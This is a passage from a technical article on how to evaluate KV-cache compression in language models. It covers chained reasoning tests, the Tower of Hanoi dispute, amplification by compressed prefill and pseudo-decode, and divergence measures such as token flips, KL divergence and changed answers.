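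These tasks involve little mathematics. On Two Sum, 98% of QwQ-32B's equations were correct, yet its accuracy fell to zero when the list reached 1,000 numbers. The mistakes were in looking up numbers. In one case, the model skipped the number at position 75, so it listed every later number one position too early. In another, it correctly worked out that it needed 31,753 but said it was absent, although it had handled that number at position 156.

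In a second case study, Word Search, the model must trace a word through a grid of letters, backing up when a path fails. QwQ-32B kept retrying the same paths and found only about five distinct ones on average.

Public scores also suggest that carrying out an algorithm takes more than mathematical skill. GPT-5 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by about 3 points on AIME 2025 but by 18 at Level 1. Much of the difference probably comes from how well each model keeps working through a long procedure and tracks intermediate results. This emphasis is partly an advantage for testing a compressed cache, because rounding or deleting cache entries would make it harder to find an exact number from thousands of tokens ago. But a compression method could fail here and still do well on competition problems, where the model usually repeats its important results.

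### Right answers without the work, and wrong ones for lack of room

A model can get the last answer in a chain right without solving the earlier problems. In *R-Horizon*'s chains, the last answer should be right only if all the earlier ones are, but models got the last answer right far more often than the whole chain. *R-Horizon* suggests that the models may have seen the problems in training. A memorized answer still works because the linking rule always restores the problem's original number, and therefore its original answer. A model that remembers 204 minutes from the walking problem can give that answer after miscounting the token game. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* avoids this by choosing a new number for the second question, so that its answer changes, and recomputing the answer with code.

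Other shortcuts come from the problems themselves. One LeetCode exercise asks for all sets of three numbers in a list that add up to zero. If there are none, a model can give up after a few attempts, reply "no solution" and be right. To remove such exercises, Ding and colleagues tried testing GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on five Level 3 inputs per exercise and discarding any exercise where either model solved all five. This removes the easiest exercises but keeps one that a model can guess correctly only four times in five. Measuring output length is a useful second check, since a correct response much shorter than the required steps is suspect.

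Errors can also cancel. *Faith and Fate* (2023), an early study of how errors spread through multi-step tasks, describes a model in which each step can turn a correct state into a wrong one with probability ε, and a wrong state into a correct one with probability at most c. If recovery happens with probability exactly c, the share of correct states after many steps settles at

c / (c + ε)

and doesn't fall to zero. Suppose the task is to say whether a long sum is odd or even. Every mistake about an odd or even number flips the result, and a second one flips it back, so c equals ε and accuracy settles at 50%. With error rates of 1% for the baseline and 2% for the compressed model, they would score 57% and 51% after 100 steps. On a task where errors never cancel, the same rates would give 37% and 13%. So a task with few possible answers can hide most of the damage.

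*Scheherazade* (2024) links GSM8K problems through "if … then … else" branches, which have a similar weakness. Since there are only two branches, a model can get the first problem wrong and still take the right branch.

*CodeWalk* (2026) may be a case of cancellation in practice. It joins up to ten pieces of code and asks how the running time of the whole grows with the size of the input, n. If the first piece turns n items into n², a second piece that would take n log n steps on its own takes about n² log n. *CodeWalk* notes that a mistake about the size of one piece's output therefore leads to the wrong input size for every later piece.

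But GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell only from 68.8% on one piece to 35.0% on ten, while raising the single-piece accuracy to the tenth power predicts about 2%. The total depends only on the slowest piece, so the model can misjudge the running time of a faster piece without changing the answer. That could explain much of the difference, though the pieces may also be easier in a chain than the single problems suggest. Grading the result of every stage, where the task allows it, would distinguish between these explanations.

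The opposite failure occurs when a model that could have done the work gives a wrong answer. Some models stop partway. In one *R-Horizon* example, a model solved the token game in 3,154 tokens, then left out the 4 hours when it restated the walking problem, found the restated problem unsolvable and wrote "I think I've spent too much time". Other models shorten a repetitive answer by saying that the pattern continues. For this reason, Liu, Dong and colleagues told models to answer all the questions "regardless of their number".

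Long tasks can also exceed the output cap. Qwen3-4B uses about 12,500 tokens per AIME problem, so a chain of five would need about 62,000. That is nearly twice the usual cap in compression papers and just under the 64,000 that *R-Horizon* allowed most models. In *CodeWalk*, Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 53.8% on one piece of code to 3.8% on two, almost entirely because it used up its token budget before giving an answer. Someone who saw only the two scores would think that the model couldn't combine two pieces of code.

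### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle with adjustable length. The researchers gradually made the puzzles larger, and accuracy on each kind fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. They concluded that current reasoning models had a fundamental limit. The paper drew wide attention and quick objections.

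Their best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For three disks, the solver moves the top two to the spare peg (3 moves), moves the largest disk to the target peg (1 move), and puts the other two back on top of it (3 moves), for a total of 7. The models had to list every move, so each extra disk roughly doubled the length of the answer.

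Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test measured whether models had room to write out every move and were willing to do so. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a 12-disk solution needs 41,000 tokens. A 15-disk solution needs 328,000, far more than the output limits of 64,000 and 100,000 tokens that Lawsen considered. Some models stopped early on purpose, and one wrote that it did so "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

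Lawsen also found a plain mistake in River Crossing, another of the puzzles, where pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and marked every attempt as a failure.

The mistake was real, but output limits explain less of the failure than they first seem to. The models already failed at 7 or 8 disks, though the 255 moves for 8 disks take only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at 6 or 7 disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list after each move. He corrected this and acknowledged that the models failed well before the real limit, but still attributed the failure to models stopping before they had to.

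In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing cases and the towers with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that with 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. A model that merely stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list of moves. Random sampling could not explain the failures either, since DeepSeek-R1 still failed at 8 disks when the software always picked the most likely token.

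Asking for a program doesn't answer the original question either. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model can write the solution from memory without carrying out a single move. A test of long generation should prevent shortcuts like this.

A replication by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, supports one side on Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing. For Hanoi, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks on. For River Crossing, they tested only solvable cases, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The exact figures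 are rough because the study ran ten trials per setting on one model, but the contrast is large.

Both sides had treated the size of a puzzle as a measure of length. In River Crossing, a larger puzzle can be easier because a roomy boat allows a simple, repeatable pattern. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move seems to be harder for the model when there are more disks, even if it has to write only a few moves. The difficulty of a step varies in both puzzles, so neither can show on its own how length affects accuracy.

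The Tower of Hanoi also has only a narrow range of useful sizes for comparing compression methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks and began to fail at 8, so only the sizes in between would reveal moderate damage in a model like it. Recording the first wrong move in each attempt would give more information than recording only whether the attempt passed or failed.

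## Amplify small differences until they reach the final answer

Longer problems give small errors more chances to affect the final answer, but they take more computing time and make the uncompressed model fail more often too. Another option, called amplification, is to keep the problems short and compress more heavily than in normal use, until the weaker of two methods starts to get answers wrong.

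Li and colleagues needed to amplify small differences because their method must choose among many ways of compressing the same model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they sorted the 32 layers into six groups with five precision settings each, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A search program tried 200 combinations under each of two memory limits, using the first 200 GSM8K problems. Each problem counts for half a percentage point of accuracy, so many of the combinations would probably have tied in an ordinary run.

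They compress the cache while the model reads the prompt, fill the prompt with worked solutions, and use problems in which one wrong step ruins the answer. They chose mathematics because of cases like the dance-class problem, where one changed sign turned a correct solution into a wrong answer. Changing a word in an essay often does no harm.

### Start the errors in the prompt

In KIVI's original design, prefill is exact, so every number in the cache has only one rounding error. The first output token has no rounding error because the model computes it before using the rounded cache.

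Li and colleagues changed prefill so that its attention steps also use rounded keys and values. The first layer's output is then slightly wrong, and the errors build up from layer to layer, as they do in decoding.

| | Ordinary prefill | Compressed prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens attend to | Exact keys and values | Rounded keys and values |
| Error in the first layer's cache | One rounding | One rounding |
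| Error in the last layer's cache | One rounding | One rounding, plus errors from all earlier layers |
| First output token | Exact | Already affected |

For a method that rounds each token separately and keeps no recent tokens exact, reading a text this way is nearly the same calculation as writing it one token at a time. Compressed prefill therefore produces much of the error of a long output before the model generates any tokens. KIVI, however, keeps the most recent tokens exact during decoding. If the software rounds a whole prompt at once, the tokens in the middle of the prompt lose this protection, and the test is harsher on KIVI than decoding would be.

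### Fill the prompt with worked solutions

A GSM8K question is only a few sentences long, so compressing it alone would add little error. Li and colleagues put 4, 8 or 16 solved problems in front of it. At roughly 200 tokens each, 16 solved problems add about 3,000 tokens.

They formatted these examples in two ways. The first puts the examples before the question as plain text. The second uses two lm-evaluation-harness options, `fewshot_as_multiturn` and `apply_chat_template`, to turn each example question into a user message and each solution into a model reply, which gives the model a long record of what looks like its own reasoning.

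They compared KIVI with a simpler per-token scheme. KIVI used groups of 32 numbers and kept up to 32 recent tokens exact. The per-token scheme rounded each token's keys and values separately and kept nothing exact. These are some of the GSM8K scores, in percent. The last column gives scores for the mixture of precisions that the search chose for KIVI, averaging 3.25 bits for Llama, 3.17 for the 3B Qwen model and 3.92 for the 7B one.

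| Model and examples | 16-bit | KIVI, 4-bit | KIVI, 2-bit | Per-token, 4-bit | Per-token, 2-bit | Chosen mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 as text | 76.4 | 75.7 | 60.7 | 72.4 | 1.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 as text | 78.5 | 78.4 | 59.3 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 as chat | 83.3 | 83.3 | 66.9 | 81.0 | 2.0 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 as text | 60.2 | 61.6 | 5.5 | 18.9 | 1.0 | 60.7 |
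| Qwen2.5-3B, 16 as text | 70.2 | 70.7 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 1.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 16 as chat | 64.9 | 64.1 | 5.9 | 24.6 | 1.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 as text | 80.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 as text | 82.2 | 15.5 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 as chat | 75.4 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 60.4 |

The test clearly separates some methods. On the 3B Qwen model, KIVI at 4 bits stays within two points of the baseline, while the per-token scheme, also at 4 bits, loses at least 40 points. On Llama, the two methods differ by only 2 to 5 points.

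The worked examples seem to amplify the damage less than one might expect, because the loss does not always grow as the evaluator adds more of them. For Llama with KIVI at 2 bits, the loss grows from 15.6 points with 4 examples to 16.6 with 8 and 19.3 with 16, but in chat form it is 17.1, 17.7 and 16.5. Qwen2.5-7B with KIVI at 4 bits improves with more examples, from 7.4% to 11.4% to 15.5%. The model also learns from the examples how to solve and format the problems, and this can outweigh the added error. The uncompressed 3B model gains 10 points when the number of examples goes from 4 to 16.

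Amplification is easier to see in another experiment, for which Li and colleagues state that they compressed the cache during prefill. These are the scores in percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with KIVI at 4 bits and examples in chat form:

| Examples | 16-bit | 4-bit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.3 | 50.8 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 60.0 | 48.5 | 11.5 |
| 16 | 64.6 | 48.4 | 16.2 |

In the first experiment, the same model with the same number of bits lost less than one point in chat form, however many examples it was given. This would make sense if worked examples amplify errors only when the model reads them through a compressed cache. The effect also depends on the model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tested the same way as the 3B Qwen model, lost 3.7, 3.2 and 4.6 points.

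Each compressed score needs an uncompressed baseline with the same examples, because examples change the baseline too. With 16 examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 79.6% uncompressed and 78.0% with a K4V2 cache, so compression lowers its score by 1.6 points. Li and colleagues point out that the 78.0% still beats the uncompressed model with 4 examples (76.2%), and they see this as an advantage of longer chains of thought. However, the added examples lengthen the prompt rather than the model's own chain of thought.

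### Why does the same method score 60.7% and 4.3%?

With four examples as text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with KIVI at 2 bits solves 60.7% of GSM8K in the first table above. In the experiment that also covered TriviaQA and MMLU, it solves 4.3%. Compressed prefill is the obvious explanation, because Li and colleagues describe it only for the second experiment.

Several other results fit this explanation. The uncompressed scores are identical in both experiments, so the problems and prompts were probably the same. Other KIVI scores are also lower in the second experiment. For example, Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits drops from 7.4% to 0.7%.

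The per-token results fit less well. In both experiments, Llama with four examples solves 955 of the 1,319 problems at 4 bits and 23 at 2 bits. If only one experiment had compressed the prefill, at least the 4-bit count should have differed. With eight examples, the 4-bit scores do differ, at 75.1% and 72.0%. Li and colleagues may have reused the four-example runs, or they may have compressed the prefill in some runs of the first experiment too.

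The rounding program is a second possible cause. They ran the low-scoring experiment with HQQ, through Hugging Face's software. The README that Li and colleagues published with their code lists HQQ and two alternatives, with a plain "vanilla" version as the default. The paper doesn't specify which one produced the 60.7%. The README also explains the grouping setting only for the vanilla version, so the same setting could produce different groups in HQQ. At 2 bits, different groups could easily change the score a lot.

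The README includes a switch for compressing the prefill, `force_quant`, but doesn't say how it was set for each result. So the paper and the README don't establish what caused the 56-point gap. Compressing the prefill may well account for most of it, but so could the choice of rounding program. Four runs would show how much each contributes: HQQ and the vanilla version, each with the switch on and off, and everything else the same.

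The uncertainty also affects the comparison between methods. At 2 bits, KIVI beats the per-token scheme by 59 points in one experiment and by less than 3 in the other. Anyone who publishes an amplified result should therefore state whether the prefill was compressed, which program did the rounding, how it grouped the numbers, and how many recent tokens it left unrounded.

### Pseudo-decode

Muller and colleagues developed a different way to make errors build up, which they call pseudo-decode. It uses a fixed text instead of the model's own output:

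1. Divide the text into blocks of *b* tokens.
2. Run the model on the first block, then compress that block's keys and values and store them.
3. Run the model on the next block, which can read the first block only in compressed form.
4. Compress the second block as well, and continue to the end.

The keys and values of the third block are already slightly wrong before the software rounds them, because the model computed them from two compressed blocks. Errors enter the cache the same way in real decoding, but pseudo-decode is much faster because the model processes all the tokens of a block in parallel. Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 12,477 tokens per AIME problem. A text of that length takes 98 passes with blocks of 128 tokens, compared with 12,477 decoding steps.

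Smaller blocks make the test harsher because the software compresses each token sooner, so later tokens attend to fewer uncompressed neighbors. If one block covers the whole text, pseudo-decode becomes ordinary prefill and no errors build up.

To see whether errors really accumulate, Muller and colleagues measured the attention error, which is the size of the difference between an attention layer's output with and without compression:

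error = ‖o − ô‖

Here o is the exact output and ô is the output with the compressed cache. They averaged this over all layers of Qwen3-4B and plotted it against text length. The static curves come from ordinary prefill, and the accumulating curves come from pseudo-decode. They plotted both curves for KIVI and their own method, KVarN.

KVarN had the smaller error at every length, and its advantage over KIVI grew as the text got longer. To isolate the effect of accumulation, they subtracted the advantage in the static setting from the advantage in the accumulating one:

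extra advantage = (KIVI − KVarN, accumulating) − (KIVI − KVarN, static)

This difference also grew with length. A static test would have ranked the two methods correctly but understated KVarN's advantage on long texts.

The explanation that Muller and colleagues propose is that most of the largest errors come from getting the length of a key vector wrong, rather than its direction. They split the squared error of a key K and its recovered version K̂ into two terms, where θ is the angle between the vectors:

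‖K − K̂‖² = (‖K‖ − ‖K̂‖)² + 2‖K‖‖K̂‖(1 − cos θ)

The first term is the error in length and the second is the error in direction. If rounding makes a key 10% too long, an attention score of 10 becomes 11, and the token's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Such errors can compound when they feed into the next block. KVarN stores an extra scale that keeps the lengths nearly right.

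Ranking methods by average error alone could make a method with a few very large errors look better than it is. In the same work, Muller and colleagues improved the model's output probabilities more by replacing the largest 5% of errors with exact values than by fixing the other 95%, even though the other 95% contained more of the total squared error.

They also applied pseudo-decode to the needle-in-a-haystack test, which asks the model to find one sentence in a long text. The needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park. They hid it at ten different depths in essays by Paul Graham, at ten lengths from 3,112 to 31,129 tokens. A reply got 10 points if it contained both "sandwich" and "Dolores", and 5 if it contained only one.

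In the usual version, the model reads all the essays exactly and uses the compressed cache only when it answers. In the accumulating version, the longest text goes through more than 240 rounds of compression with 128-token blocks. Muller and colleagues found the usual version much easier, and most papers on cache compression use it, so a perfect score in such a paper is weak evidence about decoding.

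The test remains crude even with pseudo-decode. It has only one result for each combination of depth and length, so a few lucky answers can change the overall result. It also uses a standard sentence that has been public since 2023, which a model may recognize. A second retrieval test in the same paper avoids this problem by having the model retrieve a random 10-character code from a list of up to 600 lines.

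### How much to amplify

Adding steps amplifies a small difference in per-step accuracy only up to a point, according to the p^t model from earlier. A method that gets 99.9% of steps right leads one at 99.8% by 1 percentage point in final accuracy after 10 steps, and by a maximum of 25 points after about 693. After 3,000 steps the lead is less than 5 points, because both methods nearly always fail.

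An evaluator rarely knows the error rate per step, but the best strength can be found from the scores themselves. Let A be the success rate of the better method, and suppose the worse one makes k times as many fatal errors. If the errors are rare at each step, the worse method's success rate is about A^k. The gap A − A^k is largest when

A = k^(−1/(k − 1))

and at that point it equals A(1 − 1/k).

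| Fatal errors of the worse method, relative to the better one | Best score for the better method | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 40% | 6.7 points |
| 1.5 times | 44% | 14.8 points |
| 2 times | 50% | 25.0 points |
| 4 times | 63% | 47.2 points |

So a good target is for the better method to solve between 40% and 60% of the problems. Amplification also has a limit. In this model, if one method makes only 20% more fatal errors than the other, no choice of strength produces a gap of more than 7 points.

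Real results rise and fall in a similar way. In the experiment with compressed prefill, Li and colleagues ran KIVI and the per-token scheme at several precisions. With four examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved this many of the 1,319 GSM8K problems:

| Cache | KIVI | Per-token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,002 | 1,010 | −8 |
| 4-bit | 984 | 955 | 29 |
| K4V2 | 883 | 753 | 130 |
| K2V4 | 148 | 21 | 127 |
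| 2-bit | 57 | 23 | 34 |

K4V2 gives the most useful comparison because both methods still solve more than half of the problems. At 8 bits, neither loses enough accuracy to tell them apart, and at 2 bits both fail almost completely. But lowering the precision is a questionable way to amplify differences, because it changes the method being tested. Someone who wants to deploy a 4-bit cache needs to know how the 4-bit version behaves, so making the prompt or task harder at the same precision is better.

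When a method scores close to zero, the test can no longer measure further damage. This floor effect is clear for the per-token scheme at 2 bits, which scored between 0.7% and 2.5% in the first experiment across all three models, every number of examples and both formats. The uncompressed models' scores differ by up to 27 points, but under this scheme the difference is less than 2 points.

When scores are near the floor, rankings are mostly noise. With four examples in the prompt, the per-token scheme on Llama solved 21 problems using K2V4 (2-bit keys and 4-bit values) and 23 using 2 bits for both. With eight examples, the counts were 39 and 26, and with 16 they were 28 and 36. The order changed twice, even though K2V4 stores the values more precisely.

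When scores are at the floor, the version with fewer bits can even rank higher. On the science test GPQA, Li and colleagues report an average of 6.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the 4-bit per-token scheme and 20.5% with the 2-bit one. Both versions are broken, since random guessing among four options would give 25%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the 4-bit version more often failed to give an answer that the software could read.

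How much to amplify depends on how much the methods already reduce accuracy. *Kitty* (2026), another quantization method, starts from the observation that 4 bits preserve accuracy while 2 bits often reduce it, especially in long-context reasoning. It keeps a small share of the key channels at higher precision to prevent this loss. A comparison of 2-bit methods on AIME may therefore need no amplification, but two 4-bit methods will often tie without it.

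It helps to start with compressed prefill and a few examples, then add examples or shrink the blocks until the scores reach the target range. These changes damage only the compressed models. Chaining problems together makes the baseline fail too, so the evaluator also has to watch the baseline's score. Either way, the amplification strength should be set on separate problems, preferably using a method outside the comparison. Otherwise, evaluators could easily pick the strength that makes their own method look best, even by accident.

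### Does the ranking hold in ordinary use?

The main objection to amplification is that it may not increase every method's errors by the same factor. Suppose that method A makes a fatal error in 0.05% of steps and method B in 0.1%, and that a problem has 100 steps. These are the scores without amplification and with two kinds of it:

| Test | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 95.1% | 90.5% |
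| Ten times the errors for both | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| 20 times for A, five times for B | 36.6% | 60.6% |

In the second row, amplification widens a gap of less than 5 points to 24. In the third row, it reverses the ranking, and a reader could not detect the reversal from the amplified scores.

This could happen when a method treats the prompt and the output differently. SnapKV, PyramidKV and KVzip compress only the cache entries of the prompt. Muller and colleagues set them to shrink the prompt's cache sevenfold and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find a code in a list of 100 lines. The three methods scored 77%, 61% and 80%, while KVarN and the uncompressed model both scored 100%. With 600 lines, the three were only 4 to 6 points below the uncompressed model. A test that amplifies errors in the prompt's cache would rank them low. On an AIME problem with a 200-token prompt, they would probably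 do almost no harm, but they would also save almost no memory.

The text also differs from a real chain of thought. Worked examples are correct solutions, and pseudo-decode uses the same text for every method, so neither contains the token flips that can derail real reasoning. An amplified test mostly measures how well a model reads through a damaged cache, so it is of little use for evaluating a method that mainly makes the model worse at checking its own work.

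Li and colleagues argue that sensitivity to compression is a property of the model, not the prompt. In their measurements, largely the same layers had large errors on GSM8K problems and in general conversations. But they used only the first 20 prompts from each source, and they rounded the cache afterwards, so errors couldn't accumulate. The measurements support their claim about which layers are sensitive, but don't show that two methods will still rank the same way over a long output.

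The GPQA results are better evidence that large differences carry over. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the search on GSM8K selected a per-token mixture that averages 4 bits. On GPQA, this mixture scored 32.5%, close to the uncompressed model's 32.7% and far above the uniform 4-bit scheme's 6.6%. But the test used prompts with 5 to 20 worked examples and a model that doesn't reason at length, so it can't show whether the choice would hold for a 10,000-token chain of thought.

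The evaluator can check the ranking directly on a subset of problems:

1. Choose at least five methods or settings, including one that does clear damage.
2. Run all of them on the same long-output problems without amplification, and then run the amplified test.
3. Go through every pair that differs clearly in the ordinary run, and see whether the amplified test puts the two in the same order.
4. If a method changes places with several others, don't use the amplified test to judge that method.

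Muller and colleagues' results for seven compression methods on Qwen3-4B show how such a check might turn out, with code retrieval in place of an amplified test. Of the 21 pairs of methods, average retrieval accuracy and MATH-500 accuracy put 17 in the same order and three in the opposite order, and one pair is tied on retrieval. (This counts their rotation-only baseline as QuaRot.) All three reversals involve TurboQuant, which ranks second on retrieval but fifth on MATH-500 and sixth on AIME 2024. Someone who looked only at the overall agreement would have trusted the retrieval test and misjudged TurboQuant.

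The check can't cover pairs that tie in the ordinary run, which are the pairs for which amplification is most useful. If the test gets the clear pairs right, it is more likely to be right about the close ones, but it may still be wrong. A sensible compromise is to use amplification to rule out weak methods with little compute, then compare the remaining ones on many ordinary problems with long outputs.

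The evaluator can also replace the short GSM8K solutions with chains of thought that the uncompressed model wrote for similar problems, feeding them through pseudo-decode before the question. This text is closer to what the model would write itself because it contains the hesitations, repeated results and corrections of real long reasoning, but it still doesn't contain the compressed model's own mistakes.

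Even a reliable ranking doesn't predict how much accuracy a method will lose in normal use. On their conference slides, Li and colleagues report that uniform 4-bit compression lowers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by more than 67%, but they measured this on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt. To estimate the loss on another task, an evaluator has to run it without amplification.

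## Measure the reasoning before the final answer

A run without amplification produces much more evidence than its score reflects. Qwen3-4B's outputs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 contain about 374,000 tokens, but final-answer accuracy depends on only one number in each output. An evaluator can also compare the compressed model with the baseline at every token, or grade the reasoning itself. Both approaches detect differences too small to change many final answers, but it is harder to tell which of them matter.

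### The first token flip

The simplest comparison is to have both models solve the same problem, always choosing the most likely token, and count how many tokens they share before they first differ. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) proposes this count for compressed models under the name "first divergent token".

After the first flip, the models are continuing different texts, so comparing them position by position is no longer meaningful. The first flip also tends to come early in a long output. If the compressed model prefers a different token at 1% of positions, the first flip comes around token 100 on average, and a 12,477-token output has about 125 such positions.

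An early first flip is weak evidence of damage, because changes other than compression also cause flips. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares TinyLlama-1.1B's outputs on GSM8K in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. A single flip typically changed the rest of the solution. On 24 of 59 prompts, the two outputs differed in length, by as much as 236 tokens.

To compare later positions too, evaluators replay a fixed text. The baseline first generates a solution. The software then runs the compressed model on that solution, recording the token it would have generated at each position but continuing with the baseline's token. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure so that each recorded flip comes from the compression, not from an earlier flip.

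| | Replaying a fixed text | Each model writes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that can be compared | All | Those up to the first flip |
| Cache errors build up | Only if the software compresses the cache along the way, as in pseudo-decode | Yes |
| A wrong token can mislead later steps | No | Yes |
| The model can repair its mistakes | No | Yes |
| Tests the final answer | No | Yes |

Replay can show where and how often compression changes the model's choices. To see how those changes affect a solution, the evaluator has to let the compressed model write one.

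### How far the probabilities move

Counting flips ignores how close each decision was. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares all the next-token probabilities instead. If the baseline gives token v the probability p(v) and the compressed model gives it q(v), the divergence at that position is

KL = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

summed over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and evaluators usually report the average over all positions.

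Take the sign in the dance-class problem from earlier, where the 2-bit model wrote a plus instead of a minus. Suppose the baseline gives the minus 50%, the plus 40% and some third token 10%, and that compression swaps the first two:

KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.112 − 0.089 + 0 ≈ 0.022

The table compares this with a position where the baseline is almost certain. It also gives the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

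| Baseline | Compressed | KL | Total variation | Token flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.022 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.051 | 0.08 | No |

The second position has more than twice the KL divergence, but the model still writes the same token. The scale of KL is also easy to misread. If compression moved 5 percentage points from the minus to the plus instead of 10, total variation would halve, but KL would drop to a quarter.

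Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, replayed fixed texts through 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models, including some copies with quantized KV caches. The share of flipped tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The ratio of flips to the square root of KL varied fourfold across models and texts. When two methods ran on the same model and text, the one with the lower KL nearly always had fewer flips. Across different models and texts, the one with the lower KL had more flips in 10.8% of pairs. KL figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

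With 16-bit output scores, the top two tokens tied exactly at about 1% of steps in the median case, so Felicio recommends computing the model's last layer at 32 bits.

Most of the changes happen where the baseline is unsure. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that in one decision model, questions with a top probability below 70% made up 16% of the set but accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed decisions, depending on the format.

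In long reasoning, many of these positions are points where the model could change direction. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) replayed MATH-500 solutions through a model with 3-bit weights. The divergence was largest at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and compression barely affected the tokens that carry out the steps. Compression can therefore make a model worse at deciding when to check its work, even if it still calculates as well as before.

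### Errors inside the cache

Developers can also measure errors before they reach the output probabilities. The attention error from the previous section, the distance between a layer's exact and compressed attention outputs, shows which layers have the largest errors and whether errors grow with length. But averaging these errors can rank methods badly.

Muller and colleagues found that repairing the largest 5% of cache errors improves the output's KL divergence more than repairing the other 95%. With KIVI on Llama-3.1-8B, more than 98% of these largest errors were in the keys.

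Suppose method A makes an error of size 1 in each of 100 cache entries, while method B makes an error of size 4 in five entries and none in the other 95. The total squared error is 100 for A and 80 for B, so B looks better on average. Muller and colleagues' result suggests that B could easily do more harm. An evaluator with access to the output probabilities should therefore use them to compare methods, and use the internal errors to locate the source of a problem.

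### Answers that change while accuracy stays level

Many of a model's answers can also change while its final score barely moves. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with their baselines question by question, counting answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These "flips" are changes in whole answers, not in individual tokens. Across six quantization schemes and seven mostly multiple-choice tests, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, where the models had to write out solutions, 12–30% flipped, compared with only 2–4% on TriviaQA.

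Rounding errors correct almost as many answers as they spoil. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of them. On MMLU, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of Llama2-70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Suppose a model with these rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. It loses 30 of those right answers and changes about 53 wrong ones. If a third of the changed wrong answers become right, it gains 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, the losses and gains are often closer to equal, because a model's second choice is right more often than a random option.

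Later work found the same thing in models that judge other models' answers. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that rounding the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions. Of these changes, 94 went in one direction and 96 in the other, so accuracy moved by only 0.07 points.

Competition mathematics problems often have hundreds of possible answers, so a model is unlikely to reach the right one by chance. But the model solves many problems on some attempts and not on others. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that exactly one of two independent runs of the same uncompressed model solves it is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for p = 0.5. To control for this when counting changed answers, the evaluator should run the baseline twice with different random seeds and count how many answers change without any compression. If the software always picks the most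 likely token, the evaluator can switch between BF16 and FP16 instead.

### Divergence is not damage

A model can differ from the baseline on any of these measures without being worse. One solution to the dance-class problem computes 20 − 4 − 4 = 12. Another computes 4 + 4 = 8, then 20 − 8 = 12. Both are correct, though they share few tokens after the first number.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested the objection on 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. They split the change in a model's score into two parts:

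compressed score = baseline score + V · (2f − 1) / N

Here N is the number of problems, V is the number that changed between right and wrong, and f is the share of those changes that were improvements. If 40 of 500 problems change and half of the changes are improvements, the score stays the same. If only a quarter are improvements, the score falls by 4 points.

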